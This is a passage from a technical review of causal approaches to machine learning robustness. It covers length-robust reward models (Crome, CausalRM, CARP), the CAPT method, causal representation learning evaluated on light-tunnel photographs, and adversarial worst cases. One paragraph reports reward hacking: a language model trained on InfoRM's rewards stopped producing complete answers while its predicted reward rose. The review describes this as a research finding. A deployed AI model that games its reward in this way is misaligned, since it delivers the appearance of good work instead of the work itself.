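4. It keeps the added pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and trains on them together with the original data.

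For example, take the question "Why do leaves turn yellow in autumn?" and three answers:

- Weak: "Because the weather gets colder."
- Improved: "Because the green chlorophyll in them breaks down and uncovers yellow pigments that were already there."
- Spoiled: "Because the green chlorophyll in them freezes solid and turns into yellow pigments before they fall."

The improved answer is 11 words longer than the weak one and the same length as the spoiled one. Suppose the reward model can only learn r = a × quality + b × length, and the improved answer is one unit higher in quality than the other two.

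| Question | Answers | Label | Difference in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | Improved and weak | Improved preferred | a + 11b |
| Leaves | Improved and spoiled | Improved preferred | a |
| "How do I reset my router?" | Improved and weak | Tie | 11b |

The first pair alone could teach the model to reward length. The second requires a positive a, and the third pushes b to zero because its answers differ in length but neither helps with a router. The equal-length pair also helps counter the bias that RRM's pairs permit, since both answers are on topic and the model cannot use length to tell them apart.

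With Δ for the difference in reward, the training loss is

−Σ log σ(Δ) − (λ/2) Σ [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ].

The first sum covers the pairs with a preferred answer and the second covers the ties, with λ = 1. Each tie contributes least when Δ = 0. (The paper prints the second term with the opposite sign, which would reward large differences between tied answers and must be a misprint.)

Srivastava and colleagues emphasise that Crome needs no list of spurious attributes. It does, however, need a correct list of quality attributes, which a language model supplies. If that language model listed "thoroughness" and lengthened answers to improve it, Crome would train the reward model to score longer answers higher on relevant questions.

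Srivastava and colleagues also prove, for an idealised version of their method, that the error in the learned reward grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious attributes. The proof assumes that no spurious attribute is an effect of a quality attribute. Length violates this assumption in the example, because explaining more takes more words. The ties under unrelated questions are meant to handle this case, but the theorem covers only the rewritten pairs.

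### Crome's results

The table gives percentage accuracy on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences. All three models start from Gemma-2-9B and take both answers as input together. Srivastava and colleagues trained RRM themselves on the same preference data.

| Category | Ordinary reward model | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.90 | 97.12 | 97.54 |
| Harder chat | 63.64 | 71.05 | 72.30 |
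| Safety | 77.48 | 74.70 | 87.14 |
| Reasoning | 85.88 | 87.27 | 94.39 |
| Average | 81.22 | 82.54 | 87.84 |

With Bradley–Terry reward models, which score each answer separately, the averages were 79.14, 83.46 and 85.46 per cent. Crome had the highest average with all three base models, but RRM did better on the harder chat questions in three of the six comparisons.

The gains in safety and reasoning may come from Gemini's knowledge rather than from removing spurious attributes. Each rewritten pair also trains the reward model on Gemini's judgements of what is safe or correct, which may be new information for a 9-billion-parameter model. When a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote the answers, Crome averaged 85.15 per cent, compared with 82.53 for RRM. Srivastava and colleagues take this as evidence that the causal method matters more than the rewriter's knowledge. But the weaker rewriter is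 still three times the size of the reward model, and the gain over RRM was half as large as with Gemini. A control in which the same rewriter made answers better or worse without targeting an attribute would separate the two explanations.

A more direct test of robustness is reWordBench, which alters the RewardBench pairs in ways that should not change the preference, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. With the Gemma rewriter, accuracy on reWordBench was 59.97 per cent for the ordinary model, 64.68 for RRM and 67.90 for Crome. Crome's ties therefore helped with changes that were not in its training data. Still, Crome lost about a fifth of its accuracy between the original pairs and the altered ones, almost as large a share as RRM lost.

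Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of N answers from the same language model, and GPT-4 compared the picks. With N = 4, Crome's pick beat RRM's in 28.0 per cent of cases and lost in 14.1 per cent, and the rest were ties. With N = 32, it won 45.5 per cent and lost 22.0 per cent. They attribute the gains at large N to robustness against rare spurious attributes. However, Crome won about two-thirds of the decided cases at every N, so its lead grew mainly because the two picks differed in quality more often.

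### CausalRM: splitting the internal representation

CausalRM changes the network instead of the data. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from h, the language model's internal summary of a prompt and answer. An encoder turns h into two random vectors, z_c with 128 numbers and z_n with 512. The first is meant to contain the "causal" factors and the second everything else, such as length. The reward is a linear function g of z_c alone.

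The encoder minimises a weighted sum of five terms. In the table, superscripts w and l refer to the preferred and the rejected answer.

| Term | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | −log σ(g(z_cʷ) − g(z_cˡ)) | Makes z_c predict preferences |
| Compression of z_c | KL(q(z_c given h) ‖ N(0, I)) for both answers | Limits the information in z_c |
| Reconstruction | ‖h − d(z_c, z_n)‖² | Keeps the information in h somewhere in the two parts |
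| Compression of z_n | KL(q(z_n given h) ‖ N(0, I)) for both answers | Limits the information in z_n |
| Adversary's loss, with its sign reversed | log σ(a(z_nʷ) − a(z_nˡ)) | Stops z_n from predicting preferences |

Here q is the encoder's distribution, N(0, I) is a standard normal distribution and d is a decoder. The adversary a is a second linear function, trained to predict preferences from z_n. Training adjusts the adversary to minimise its own loss and the encoder to increase that loss. Both updates happen in one training step because a gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the gradient passed from the adversary to the encoder.

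On held-out preferences, accuracy rose from 67.9 to 70.1 per cent for mathematics and from 70.6 to 72.3 per cent for dialogue. On unfamiliar datasets, it rose from 83.0 to 85.6 per cent and from 59.7 to 62.3 per cent, respectively. The difference was larger when Yang and colleagues trained language models with these rewards. In mathematics, 74.0 per cent of final answers were correct with CausalRM and 67.8 per cent with the ordinary reward model, although an existing method, GoalRM, reached 72.5 per cent. Another existing method, InfoRM, reached 48.0 per cent because the language model often no longer wrote complete solutions with a final answer in the required format. The predicted reward diverged sharply from the language model's accuracy, which is typical of reward hacking.

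### Predicting preferences is not the same as causing quality

The five terms separate features that predict preferences from features that do not. This differs from separating causal features from spurious ones, because a spurious feature is harmful only when it predicts the training labels. If raters preferred longer answers, the preference term draws length into z_c, where the reward can use it, the adversarial term removes it from z_n, and the reconstruction term discourages the encoder from dropping it. The part labelled "non-causal", z_n, is left with features that would have given an ordinary reward model little help in predicting preferences.

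Yang and colleagues prove that the causal factors are identifiable, up to an invertible transformation. However, the theorem requires data from several environments across which the spurious factors vary, and a learned z_c with the same distribution in all of them. The training loss has no term for environments, so the theorem does not apply to the trained model. Similarly, in Coloured MNIST, one cannot tell from a single training set that colour is the spurious feature.

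The paper also states its goal as statistical independence between the reward and the non-causal factors. A perfect reward can fail this condition. Let q be the quality of an answer and u its padding, independent of each other and each with variance 1, and let length be

ℓ := q + u.

The perfect reward, r = q, has a correlation of 0.71 with length, because better answers are longer. To make the reward independent of length, we would have to subtract the part that length predicts, which gives

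r′ = q − ½ℓ = ½(q − u).

If all the variables are normally distributed, r′ ranks two answers correctly only 75 per cent of the time. It also lowers the reward by half a unit for every unit of padding, so a language model trained on it would learn to be terse.

The right condition concerns an intervention. Under do(ℓ), the arrow from quality to length disappears, and the perfect reward satisfies

P(r | do(ℓ)) = P(r), although P(r | ℓ) ≠ P(r).

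Rewriting an answer to a different length without changing its content should not change its reward. This requirement is a form of the counterfactual invariance that Veitch and colleagues defined.

### What CausalRM's own tests measure

To test for length bias, Yang and colleagues grouped the preferred mathematical solutions by length and compared the groups' average rewards. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 and 0.12 for two methods designed to remove a known length bias, and 0.14 for a version of CausalRM with a single compressed representation. Using only preferred solutions sensibly holds correctness fixed. But the solutions answer different problems, and the Bradley–Terry loss does not determine the average reward for each problem. Harder problems tend to need longer solutions, so if the average reward falls with length, the cause might be lower rewards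 for hard problems rather than a penalty for length.

In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues planted a spurious feature by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 per cent of preferred answers and 20 per cent of rejected ones in the dialogue training data. A reward model that relied only on this phrase, and chose at random when both answers or neither contained it, would be right 80 per cent of the time in training, which is better than the ordinary model does on the clean data. In the test data, they added the phrase to 30 per cent of both preferred and rejected answers.

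| Reward model | Accuracy with the phrase (%) | Change from the model trained on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.2 | −11.4 |
| One compressed representation (InfoRM) | 66.8 | −4.0 |
| CausalRM | 70.6 | −1.7 |
| CausalRM without either compression term | 46.0 | Not reported |

CausalRM was clearly robust to the phrase, which is hard to explain from its loss, since the phrase predicted preferences and should have entered z_c. Compression accounts for about two thirds of the gain over the ordinary model, and without it CausalRM did worse than guessing. The adversary adds about 3 points. One possible reason for the robustness is that the adversary and the reward share the same underlying network. Training against the adversary may weaken an easily detected signal, such as a fixed phrase, in h and therefore in both parts. This explanation doesn't depend on the phrase being non-causal,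 so a genuine sign of quality that was equally easy to detect might be weakened too.

The paper's best causal evidence comes from an intervention in which Yang and colleagues replaced the final answer in correct solutions with a wrong one and left the rest unchanged. CausalRM's reward fell in 86.1 per cent of cases, compared with 65.0 per cent for the ordinary model and 29.1 per cent for InfoRM. Putting the right answer into wrong solutions gave similar figures. These results show that CausalRM responds more reliably to a core feature, the correctness of the final answer. A matching test for length would pad solutions without changing the mathematics.

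### Why rewrites are imperfect interventions

Such a test requires rewritten answers, usually produced by another language model. A model told to shorten an answer may also correct its spelling, make the tone more formal or drop a fact. Comparing the original with the rewrite then measures the combined effect of all these changes. Image editing raised the same problem, because traces left by the editing could be mistaken for the effect of replacing an object.

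Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for this by rewriting twice. Let S(y) be a shortened version of a long answer y, and let L(S(y)) be the result of lengthening it again. A simple estimate of the effect of length on the reward would average r(x, y) − r(x, S(y)). RATE instead averages

r(x, L(S(y))) − r(x, S(y)).

RATE compares an answer rewritten once with the same answer rewritten twice, so changes that the rewriter makes every time cancel. For example, suppose that a reward model adds 0.3 for extra length and 0.5 for tidy prose, and that the rewriter always tidies. A long, untidy original scores 0.3, and its short, tidy rewrite scores 0.5. Subtracting the rewrite's score from the original's gives −0.2, which wrongly suggests that extra length lowers the score. Rewriting the short answer to make it long again produces a long, tidy answer that scores 0.8. RATE subtracts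 0.5 from 0.8 and gets 0.3, the correct effect of length.

The errors cancel only if both rewrites leave the same traces. If lengthening adds a useful example while shortening adds nothing, the estimated effect of length will include the example's value. The effect of a trace may also depend on the attribute, as when tidy prose matters more in a long answer. Crome has the same problem in training. Its rewritten pairs usually compare an original answer with a rewrite, so the reward model can learn to recognise the rewriter's style. This style should predict the label less well than if the rewriter always produced the better answer, because in some pairs it produces the worse one. Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties between an answer and its paraphrase, but note that paraphrasing can accidentally change the quality. Ties under an unrelated question avoid this because creating them requires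 no rewriting.

### CARP: predicting the prompt from the answer

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, draw a different graph. RRM treats the contextual signal and the artefacts as effects of the answer, whereas CARP treats the corresponding variables as its causes:

X → W → Y ← Z

In the graph, X is the prompt, W the intention behind it, Y the answer and Z the artefacts. Z is assumed to be independent of X and W. If an answer serves the prompt's intention, it should be possible to work out the prompt from the answer. CARP trains a linear decoder to do this, using four answers to each of 20,000 prompts. The artefacts differ between the four answers, so they should average out. The decoder's squared error, s(x, y), measures how poorly an answer matches its prompt.

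The independence assumption is questionable, because a request for an essay produces longer answers than a request for a date. Even so, the score is insensitive to some artefacts. It has almost no correlation with length, and it favoured the original answer over a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7 per cent of cases. But it predicts which answer people prefer no better than chance, with an accuracy of 48.7 per cent.

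The reward model then minimises

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) + k [s(x, y_w) − s(x, y_l)] ).

Lu and colleagues show that the best solution is the ordinary reward minus k × s(x, y). They interpret this as a stronger causal effect of the prompt's intention. However, this solution keeps all of the ordinary reward, including any preference for length, and subtracting a score unrelated to length cannot cancel that preference.

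The trained model can't be close to this solution. With the 9-billion-parameter model, k is 64,000, so a difference of 0.001 in the score would shift the reward by 64. The score would then determine almost every comparison, and accuracy would fall to about chance. Accuracy rose instead, so the extra term probably works as a filter. If the preferred answer matches the prompt slightly worse than the rejected one, the large positive shift makes the loss almost zero and the model learns nothing from that pair. If the preferred answer matches better, the pair has its full effect. Filtering out suspicious labels may be useful, but it is not an intervention on W or Z.

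| RewardBench category | Ordinary reward model (%) | RRM (%) | CARP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.37 | 97.21 | 94.69 |
| Harder chat | 63.37 | 67.98 | 68.86 |
| Safety | 89.73 | 80.95 | 88.24 |
| Reasoning | 82.88 | 91.40 | 89.87 |
| Average | 83.09 | 84.38 | 85.42 |

These figures are for Gemma-2-9B with Bradley–Terry rewards. CARP's 1-point lead over RRM comes entirely from the harder-chat and safety categories. CARP also led by 1 point with the 2-billion-parameter model, but RRM was ahead when categories were weighted by size. Lu and colleagues had to adapt RRM's ties to their training method, which may have put RRM at a disadvantage. CARP is somewhat less accurate on safety than the ordinary model because the right response to a harmful request is often a refusal, which does not serve the intention behind the prompt. Lu and colleagues therefore switch off the extra term when the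 preferred answer matches the prompt much worse than the rejected one.

A further test, in the style of RATE, compared lengthened answers with versions of them that the rewriter had shortened again. The ordinary model favoured one particular length in about 75 per cent of cases, and CARP did so in only 52 per cent. This suggests that CARP has less length bias, although a model that responded strongly but inconsistently to length would give the same result. When the choice was between two long rewrites, one of which drifted off the topic, CARP preferred the relevant one in 64.2 per cent of cases, against 50.0 per cent for the ordinary model. CARP had only a small effect on the text that a language model produced. Using it instead of the ordinary model to choose the best of eight answers shortened the average answer from 1,667 to 1,611 characters and raised the length-adjusted win rate from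 48.3 to 49.9 per cent.

### CAPT: replacing the names of events

Researchers have also used causal graphs to study failures of safety training and errors in reasoning. Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, consider logic problems whose wording suggests an answer. A model that has often read about smoking and lung cancer may answer from that association even if the problem states a different relation. In their graph, E → X ← S → Y, the problem X is a collider, caused by both the events it mentions (E) and its logical structure (S). Only S determines the answer Y. Their method, CAPT, has a language model find the events and replace them with randomly chosen capital letters, in both training and use. Because the letters are random, they carry no information about the logical structure. Models of about 3 billion parameters trained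 this way on only 100 examples outperformed both ordinarily fine-tuned models and larger language models on two reasoning benchmarks, including versions with unfamiliar events. This intervention is cleaner than rewriting an answer to be shorter or more accurate, because renaming an event consistently cannot change what follows logically from the problem. It would not work for a reward model, which needs to know what the words in an answer mean to judge it.

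## The light tunnel: trying to recover causal variables from images

CAPT could rename the events in a logic problem because they are written in the text. A photograph contains no record of its causes, such as the brightness of a lamp, so the vision methods in earlier sections had to estimate them or rely on recorded values. Causal representation learning tries to recover these hidden causes, and the arrows between them, from the images. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested three such methods on photographs from a device that let them control the causes, and none recovered those causes consistently.

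These methods assume that a few hidden causes z = (z₁, …, z_d) produce the image x through an unknown function g, so that x = g(z). We call g the mixing function because each pixel may depend on several causes.

### Why images alone do not determine the causes

Suppose that an image has two causes, lamp brightness z₁ and camera angle z₂, and that they are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two new variables by rotating the old ones through 45 degrees:

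z₁′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2,  z₂′ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Each new variable also has mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is ½(1 − 1) = 0, and since they are jointly normal, they are independent too. The old variables can be calculated from the new ones, so a second mixing function can turn z₁′ and z₂′ into the same images with the same probabilities. Even with an unlimited number of images, we could not tell which pair is the right one.

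The choice of variables matters when someone intervenes. Raising z₁′ by 1 while holding z₂′ fixed raises both brightness and angle by 0.71, which no single control on the lamp or camera would do. Rotating by any other angle gives another pair of variables that fits the images equally well.

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) showed that the problem extends beyond normal distributions. They proved that for any two or more independent variables with a density, infinitely many transformations leave the distribution unchanged but make every new variable depend on every old one. A method therefore needs assumptions about both the model and the data. They also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the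 choice of method, and they could not pick out the good models without labels. One of the six methods was the β-VAE, which de Haan and colleagues used to encode Atari frames, so they had no guarantee that it would separate the digit from the ball and paddles in Pong.

### What interventions add

Arrows between the causes create a further ambiguity. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, give an example with two hidden causes and two measurements:

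z₂ := ε₂  z₁ := −z₂ + ε₁  x₁ := −2z₁ + 2z₂  x₂ := 2z₁ − z₂

The noise terms ε₁ and ε₂ are independent with variance 1. Substituting the first two equations into the others gives x₁ = −2ε₁ + 4ε₂ and x₂ = 2ε₁ − 3ε₂. A model whose hidden causes are ε₁ and ε₂, with no arrow between them, therefore fits the data equally well. An intervention that reduces the variance of z₂ to ¼ does not distinguish the two models, because reducing the variance of ε₂ has the same effect in the second model.

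Intervening on z₁ does help. If the intervention cuts the arrow from z₂ and leaves z₁ with variance 1, then x₁ and x₂ have variances of 8 and 5 and a covariance of −6. Changing the variance of ε₁ or ε₂ alone in the second model cannot produce these three numbers.

A perfect intervention cuts all arrows into a variable, even if the variable still varies at random afterwards. Setting the variable to a constant is a special case. The table shows which perfect interventions are enough to identify the causes under different assumptions. It also draws on *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) and *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023).

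| Result | Relations between causes | Mixing function | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One perfect intervention per cause |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Any | Polynomial | One constant setting per cause |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, two causes | Any | Any smooth function | One perfect intervention per cause |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, more causes | Any | Any smooth function | Two different perfect interventions per cause |

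The first three results also use data without interventions. All four require that different causes give different images and that the image contains no noise. They do not determine the order or scale of the causes, so a recovered "brightness" might run from 0 to 1 or from 5 to −5.

The proof by Ahuja and colleagues has two steps. If the true and the learned mixing functions are polynomials of the same degree, each learned variable must be a weighted sum of the true causes plus a constant. With degree two, for example, a learned variable that contained z² would have a square containing z⁴, which a polynomial of degree two in z cannot match. The second step uses the images in which someone fixed z₁. The method requires one learned variable to be constant on these images:

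ẑ = a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + a_d z_d + c

Since the other causes still vary, ẑ can be constant only if a₂, …, a_d are all zero. Therefore, ẑ equals z₁ up to scale and shift.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues compare how likely the same image is in two environments. If these differ only in two perfect interventions on cause i, everything else cancels, including the effect of the mixing function:

p(x in environment 1) / p(x in environment 2) = p₁(zᵢ) / p₂(zᵢ)

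The ratio depends on the image only through zᵢ, so the method can use it to isolate that cause. After a soft intervention, the right-hand side would also depend on the causes of zᵢ. Noise in the image would also prevent the cancellation, because several values of z could then produce the same image.

Ahuja and colleagues tested their method on computer-generated pictures of two balls, whose four coordinates are the causes. They scored it with the mean correlation coefficient, which is the average absolute correlation between learned variables and true causes under the best pairing. The map from coordinates to pixels is not a polynomial. With one intervention per coordinate, the method scored only 0.33–0.43. Five per coordinate raised the scores to 0.77–0.88, and nine brought little further improvement.

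Variables can score fairly high without separating the causes. The variables rotated by 45 degrees score 0.71, although each is an equal mixture of both causes. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) finds more generally that the metrics used in this field fail in ways that follow from their built-in assumptions.

In practice, an intervention may also affect several causes at once. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) allows this, but only for a linear mixing function. Even a uniquely recovered model may not describe real actions correctly. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) constructs a case in which the data meet the assumptions of Squires and colleagues, so the model is identified up to order and scale, but the actions that produced the data are not valid interventions in that model.

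### The apparatus

*The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) introduces two computer-controlled devices for testing methods on real measurements with known causes. One, the light tunnel, is a long chamber with red, green and blue LEDs at one end. The light passes through two polarisers, filters that transmit light vibrating in one direction, and then reaches a camera. Other sensors measure the light, the electric current and the polarisers' angles.

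Each photograph has five known causes: the brightness of the three colours (R, G and B) and the angles of the two polarisers (θ₁ and θ₂). The polarisers scale the light that reaches the camera by a factor proportional to

cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β₀,

where β₀ is a small amount of light that always leaks through. Leaving the leak aside, all the light that passes when the polarisers are aligned is reduced to a quarter when their angles differ by 60 degrees, and to nothing at 90 degrees.

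The formula contains only the difference between the angles, so turning both polarisers by 20 degrees does not change the brightness. If brightness were the only clue, different causes would give the same image and the theory would not apply. But reflections from the polarisers' frames form a halo near the edge of the picture that reveals each angle separately.

Gamella, Bing and Runge confirmed that the photographs contain this information by training a small network on 5,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels. Unlike the methods under test, the network had the true causes as labels during training. On 500 new images, it explained 97.6 per cent of the variation in the causes (R² = 0.976).

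Because a computer sets the five inputs, the researchers could give them whatever causal relations a method assumes. The experiment therefore tests only the assumptions about the mixing function. The photographs differ from the theory because they contain noise from the camera and from the LEDs, which switch on and off 2,000 times a second. The polarisers also change the strength of the noise, so the noise isn't simply added to a clean image.

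For comparison, the researchers trained a network to generate noise-free images from the same five inputs. If a method works on the generated images but not on the photographs, the real mixing function is probably the cause, but if it fails on both, the cause is harder to find.

### Results of the three methods

The first method, contrastive causal representation learning by Buchholz and colleagues, assumes linear relations between the causes but allows a nonlinear mixing function. Its input was 10,000 images without interventions and 10,000 for each of five interventions. Each intervention shifted the average of one cause.

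The second, CITRIS by Lippe and colleagues, uses sequences of images, with labels showing which cause, if any, someone changed at each step. Its training set had 80,000 images. Ideally, each group of learned variables would predict its own cause perfectly and the other causes not at all.

| Method and measure | Photographs | Generated images | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive method: mean correlation with true causes | 0.285 | 0.891 | 1 |
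| Contrastive method: errors in the graph | 7.6 | 2.0 | 0 |
| CITRIS: average R² for the matching cause | 0.092 | 0.120 | 1 |
| CITRIS: highest R² for another cause | 0.620 | 0.636 | 0 |

The contrastive method worked fairly well on generated images, but it recovered almost nothing from photographs, where its five runs produced very different graphs. The graph scores are inflated because the method was given the number of arrows in the true graph, which a user would not know. CITRIS failed on both kinds of images.

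The third method, by Yao and colleagues, compares different measurements of the same event to find the causes they share. For example, the photograph and the current drawn by the LEDs both depend on the three colours, while the photograph and the first angle sensor share only θ₁. The method recovered the colours reasonably well. In one set of tuning runs, R² was between 0.71 and 0.88 for the colours but only about 0.38 for each angle.

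This failure is surprising because the angle sensors measure the angles almost perfectly. The part of the model that processes sensor readings learned the angles correctly, but the part that processes photographs did not. When the researchers trained the photograph part on labelled images, it recovered the angles with an R² of 0.993. The photographs therefore contained the information and the network could extract it, but it did not learn to do so when trained without labels.

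### The explanations for the failures

Gamella and colleagues distinguish two possible reasons for failure. The data may violate a method's assumptions, or training may not find the solution that the theory guarantees.

They attribute the contrastive method's failure to the first reason, specifically to noise. The method has to detect how an intervention changes the distribution of the hidden causes, which is difficult if the same causes produce slightly different pictures each time. The contrast between 0.285 and 0.891 supports this explanation, but the generated images also differ from the photographs by smoothing out some details of the reflections. Averaging many photographs taken at identical settings could separate the two effects, because it would reduce the noise and keep the reflections.

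The other two methods did about as badly without noise, so their results do not favour either reason. Gamella and colleagues suggest that colours are easier to recover because a digital image already stores red, green and blue separately, whereas the angles have a more complicated effect. They present this as a guess made after seeing the results. They have no specific explanation for CITRIS, which has many interacting parts, and they could not rule out that different network architectures or more data would help.

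Mistakes in running the methods are a less likely explanation, because the team used the original code where possible, first checked each method on data like that in its own paper, and tried many settings. However, they skipped a step in CITRIS that uses the true causes to select among trained models, because a user would not know the true causes.

The three failures are strong evidence that these methods are not ready for ordinary photographs, though they do not show that recovery is impossible. The tunnel has only five causes, and the researchers arranged for them to follow the assumed relations. Gamella and colleagues point out that success in the tunnel would have been weaker evidence, since a method could work there and still fail on a more complicated scene.

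### Work on images in 2026

Two papers from 2026 use the tunnel's photographs for easier tasks than recovering the causes. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* does the reverse, predicting the photograph from the five known inputs. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* uses the photographs for a regression task with fixed CLIP image features.

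Researchers have recovered hidden causes from artificial images. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) recovered the exact graph of four yes-or-no causes from 10,000 simulated pictures of balls, after reducing each picture to 256 black or white values. *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals under Nuisance* (2026) recovered most of the causal factors from pairs of rendered images, even though the link between the images in each pair was noisy. This is some progress on handling randomness, but with rendered scenes rather than photographs.

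Researchers use artificial images mainly because they need to know the true causes to score a method. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) gives this reason for testing on CausalVerse, a collection of 200,000 simulated images and 3 million video frames. According to *CausalVerse* (2025), some scenes include causes that are not directly visible, such as a spring's stiffness, which a model would have to infer from how far the spring is compressed.

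Unlike ordinary photographs, simulators can supply any number of interventions. But the contrastive method's results show that a method that works on simulated images may fail on real ones, even when the two look alike. Controlled photography avoids that problem but costs more. Examples are the light tunnel and the robot experiment in which Xing and colleagues filmed a third object from both viewpoints. Simulators and controlled photography both require someone to know in advance which causes to vary. The number of interventions needed also grows with the number of causes, much as invariant risk minimisation may need more environments than there are spurious features.

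### What it means to set a pixel

Although anyone can change a pixel, choosing all the pixel values freely will practically never produce a picture of anything. This is a problem for treating the pixels themselves, rather than the hidden causes, as the causal variables. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in CIFAR-10, consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If each can take 256 levels, there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images, almost all of which look like coloured static.

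The light tunnel can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible images. Its LEDs have 256 levels each and its polarisers move in steps of a tenth of a degree, which gives about 2 × 10¹⁴ combinations of settings. Ignoring noise, the five controls can produce at most that many different pictures, out of roughly 10²⁹⁵⁹² possible images of 64 by 64 pixels.

An intervention on the scene, such as do(R = 200), changes thousands of pixels together, and physics determines how. Changing one pixel directly does not affect the LEDs or polarisers, so it can show how a classifier responds but not what would happen in the scene.

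One reply is that a causal analysis does not need pixels, because a few coarse variables such as lighting or exposure may be enough. This works better when someone has measured the variables. *CDFM* (2026) reports strong results in recovering the tunnel's causal graph from its measured variables, using a model trained only on synthetic data. But methods can still fail with measured variables. In *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026), the task was to find the five causes of one light sensor among 11 measured variables, and a competing method based on neural networks found none of them.

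Coarse variables suit questions about cameras, lighting and objects. They are less useful for defending against attacks, because a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels does not correspond to any change in lighting or exposure.

### Empty strata

Even if someone records all the coarse variables, there may be too many to adjust for. The backdoor formula averages over every combination of values of the confounders, and each combination is called a stratum. Thirty yes-or-no confounders, such as whether a picture was taken at night or outdoors, give

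2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 strata.

A million pictures can occupy at most a million of these strata, so more than 99.9 per cent are empty. If the confounders were independent and evenly split, only about 470 pairs of pictures would match on all thirty. A pair would help estimate the effect of a green background only if its two pictures also differed in background colour. Real confounders are correlated, so more pictures would match, but unusual combinations, which often matter for robustness, would still be missing.

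A regression can make predictions for strata that contain no pictures. A linear model with 30 confounders and one treatment has only 32 coefficients, and a million pictures are plenty to estimate them. But its predictions for an empty stratum assume that effects add up in the same way everywhere, which can't be tested without pictures from that stratum. The random forest that Drenkow and colleagues used for camera settings is more flexible but also has to extrapolate.

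Knowing part of the graph can make the problem much smaller, because an analyst only has to adjust for enough variables to block the backdoor paths, not for every confounder. If three of the thirty are enough, there are eight strata averaging 125,000 pictures each. The analyst needs to be right about those three, although in earlier tests with wrong graphs, a few mistakes often did limited damage.

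If an important confounder is missing from the data, a method can give a range of answers. Because the data cannot identify the hidden confounder, *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) tries different confounder distributions that fit the observed images and generates a variety of images that could result from an intervention.

### Average effects and worst cases

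Even an accurate estimate of an average causal effect would not show how a model behaves under attack. For example, a classifier might multiply each of the 3,072 values in a small image by 1 or −1, add the results, and output "cow" if the total is above a threshold. The total for a picture of a cow might be 500ε above the threshold, and a perturbation might be allowed to change each value by ε.

If the direction of each change is random, most of the changes cancel. The total then shifts by about √3072 × ε, or 55ε, so an error would require a shift of nine standard deviations, which has a probability of less than one in 10¹⁸. A tester who averaged over millions of random perturbations would conclude that they don't affect accuracy.

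An attacker instead chooses the direction of every change to lower the total, which shifts it by 3,072ε and always changes the answer. One step of FGSM finds this perturbation, and the attacker could succeed with less than a sixth of the permitted change. The same difference between sampling and searching explains how the classifiers of concentric spheres could be vulnerable despite their tiny test error.

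Searching can also be useful with coarse variables. Trying every combination of ten values for each of the tunnel's five controls takes 100,000 photographs, and shows which combination of light and angles in that grid makes a classifier do worst. Averaging over the same photographs could hide that combination if it were rare. Neither method would cover perturbations of individual pixels, because the five controls cannot produce them.
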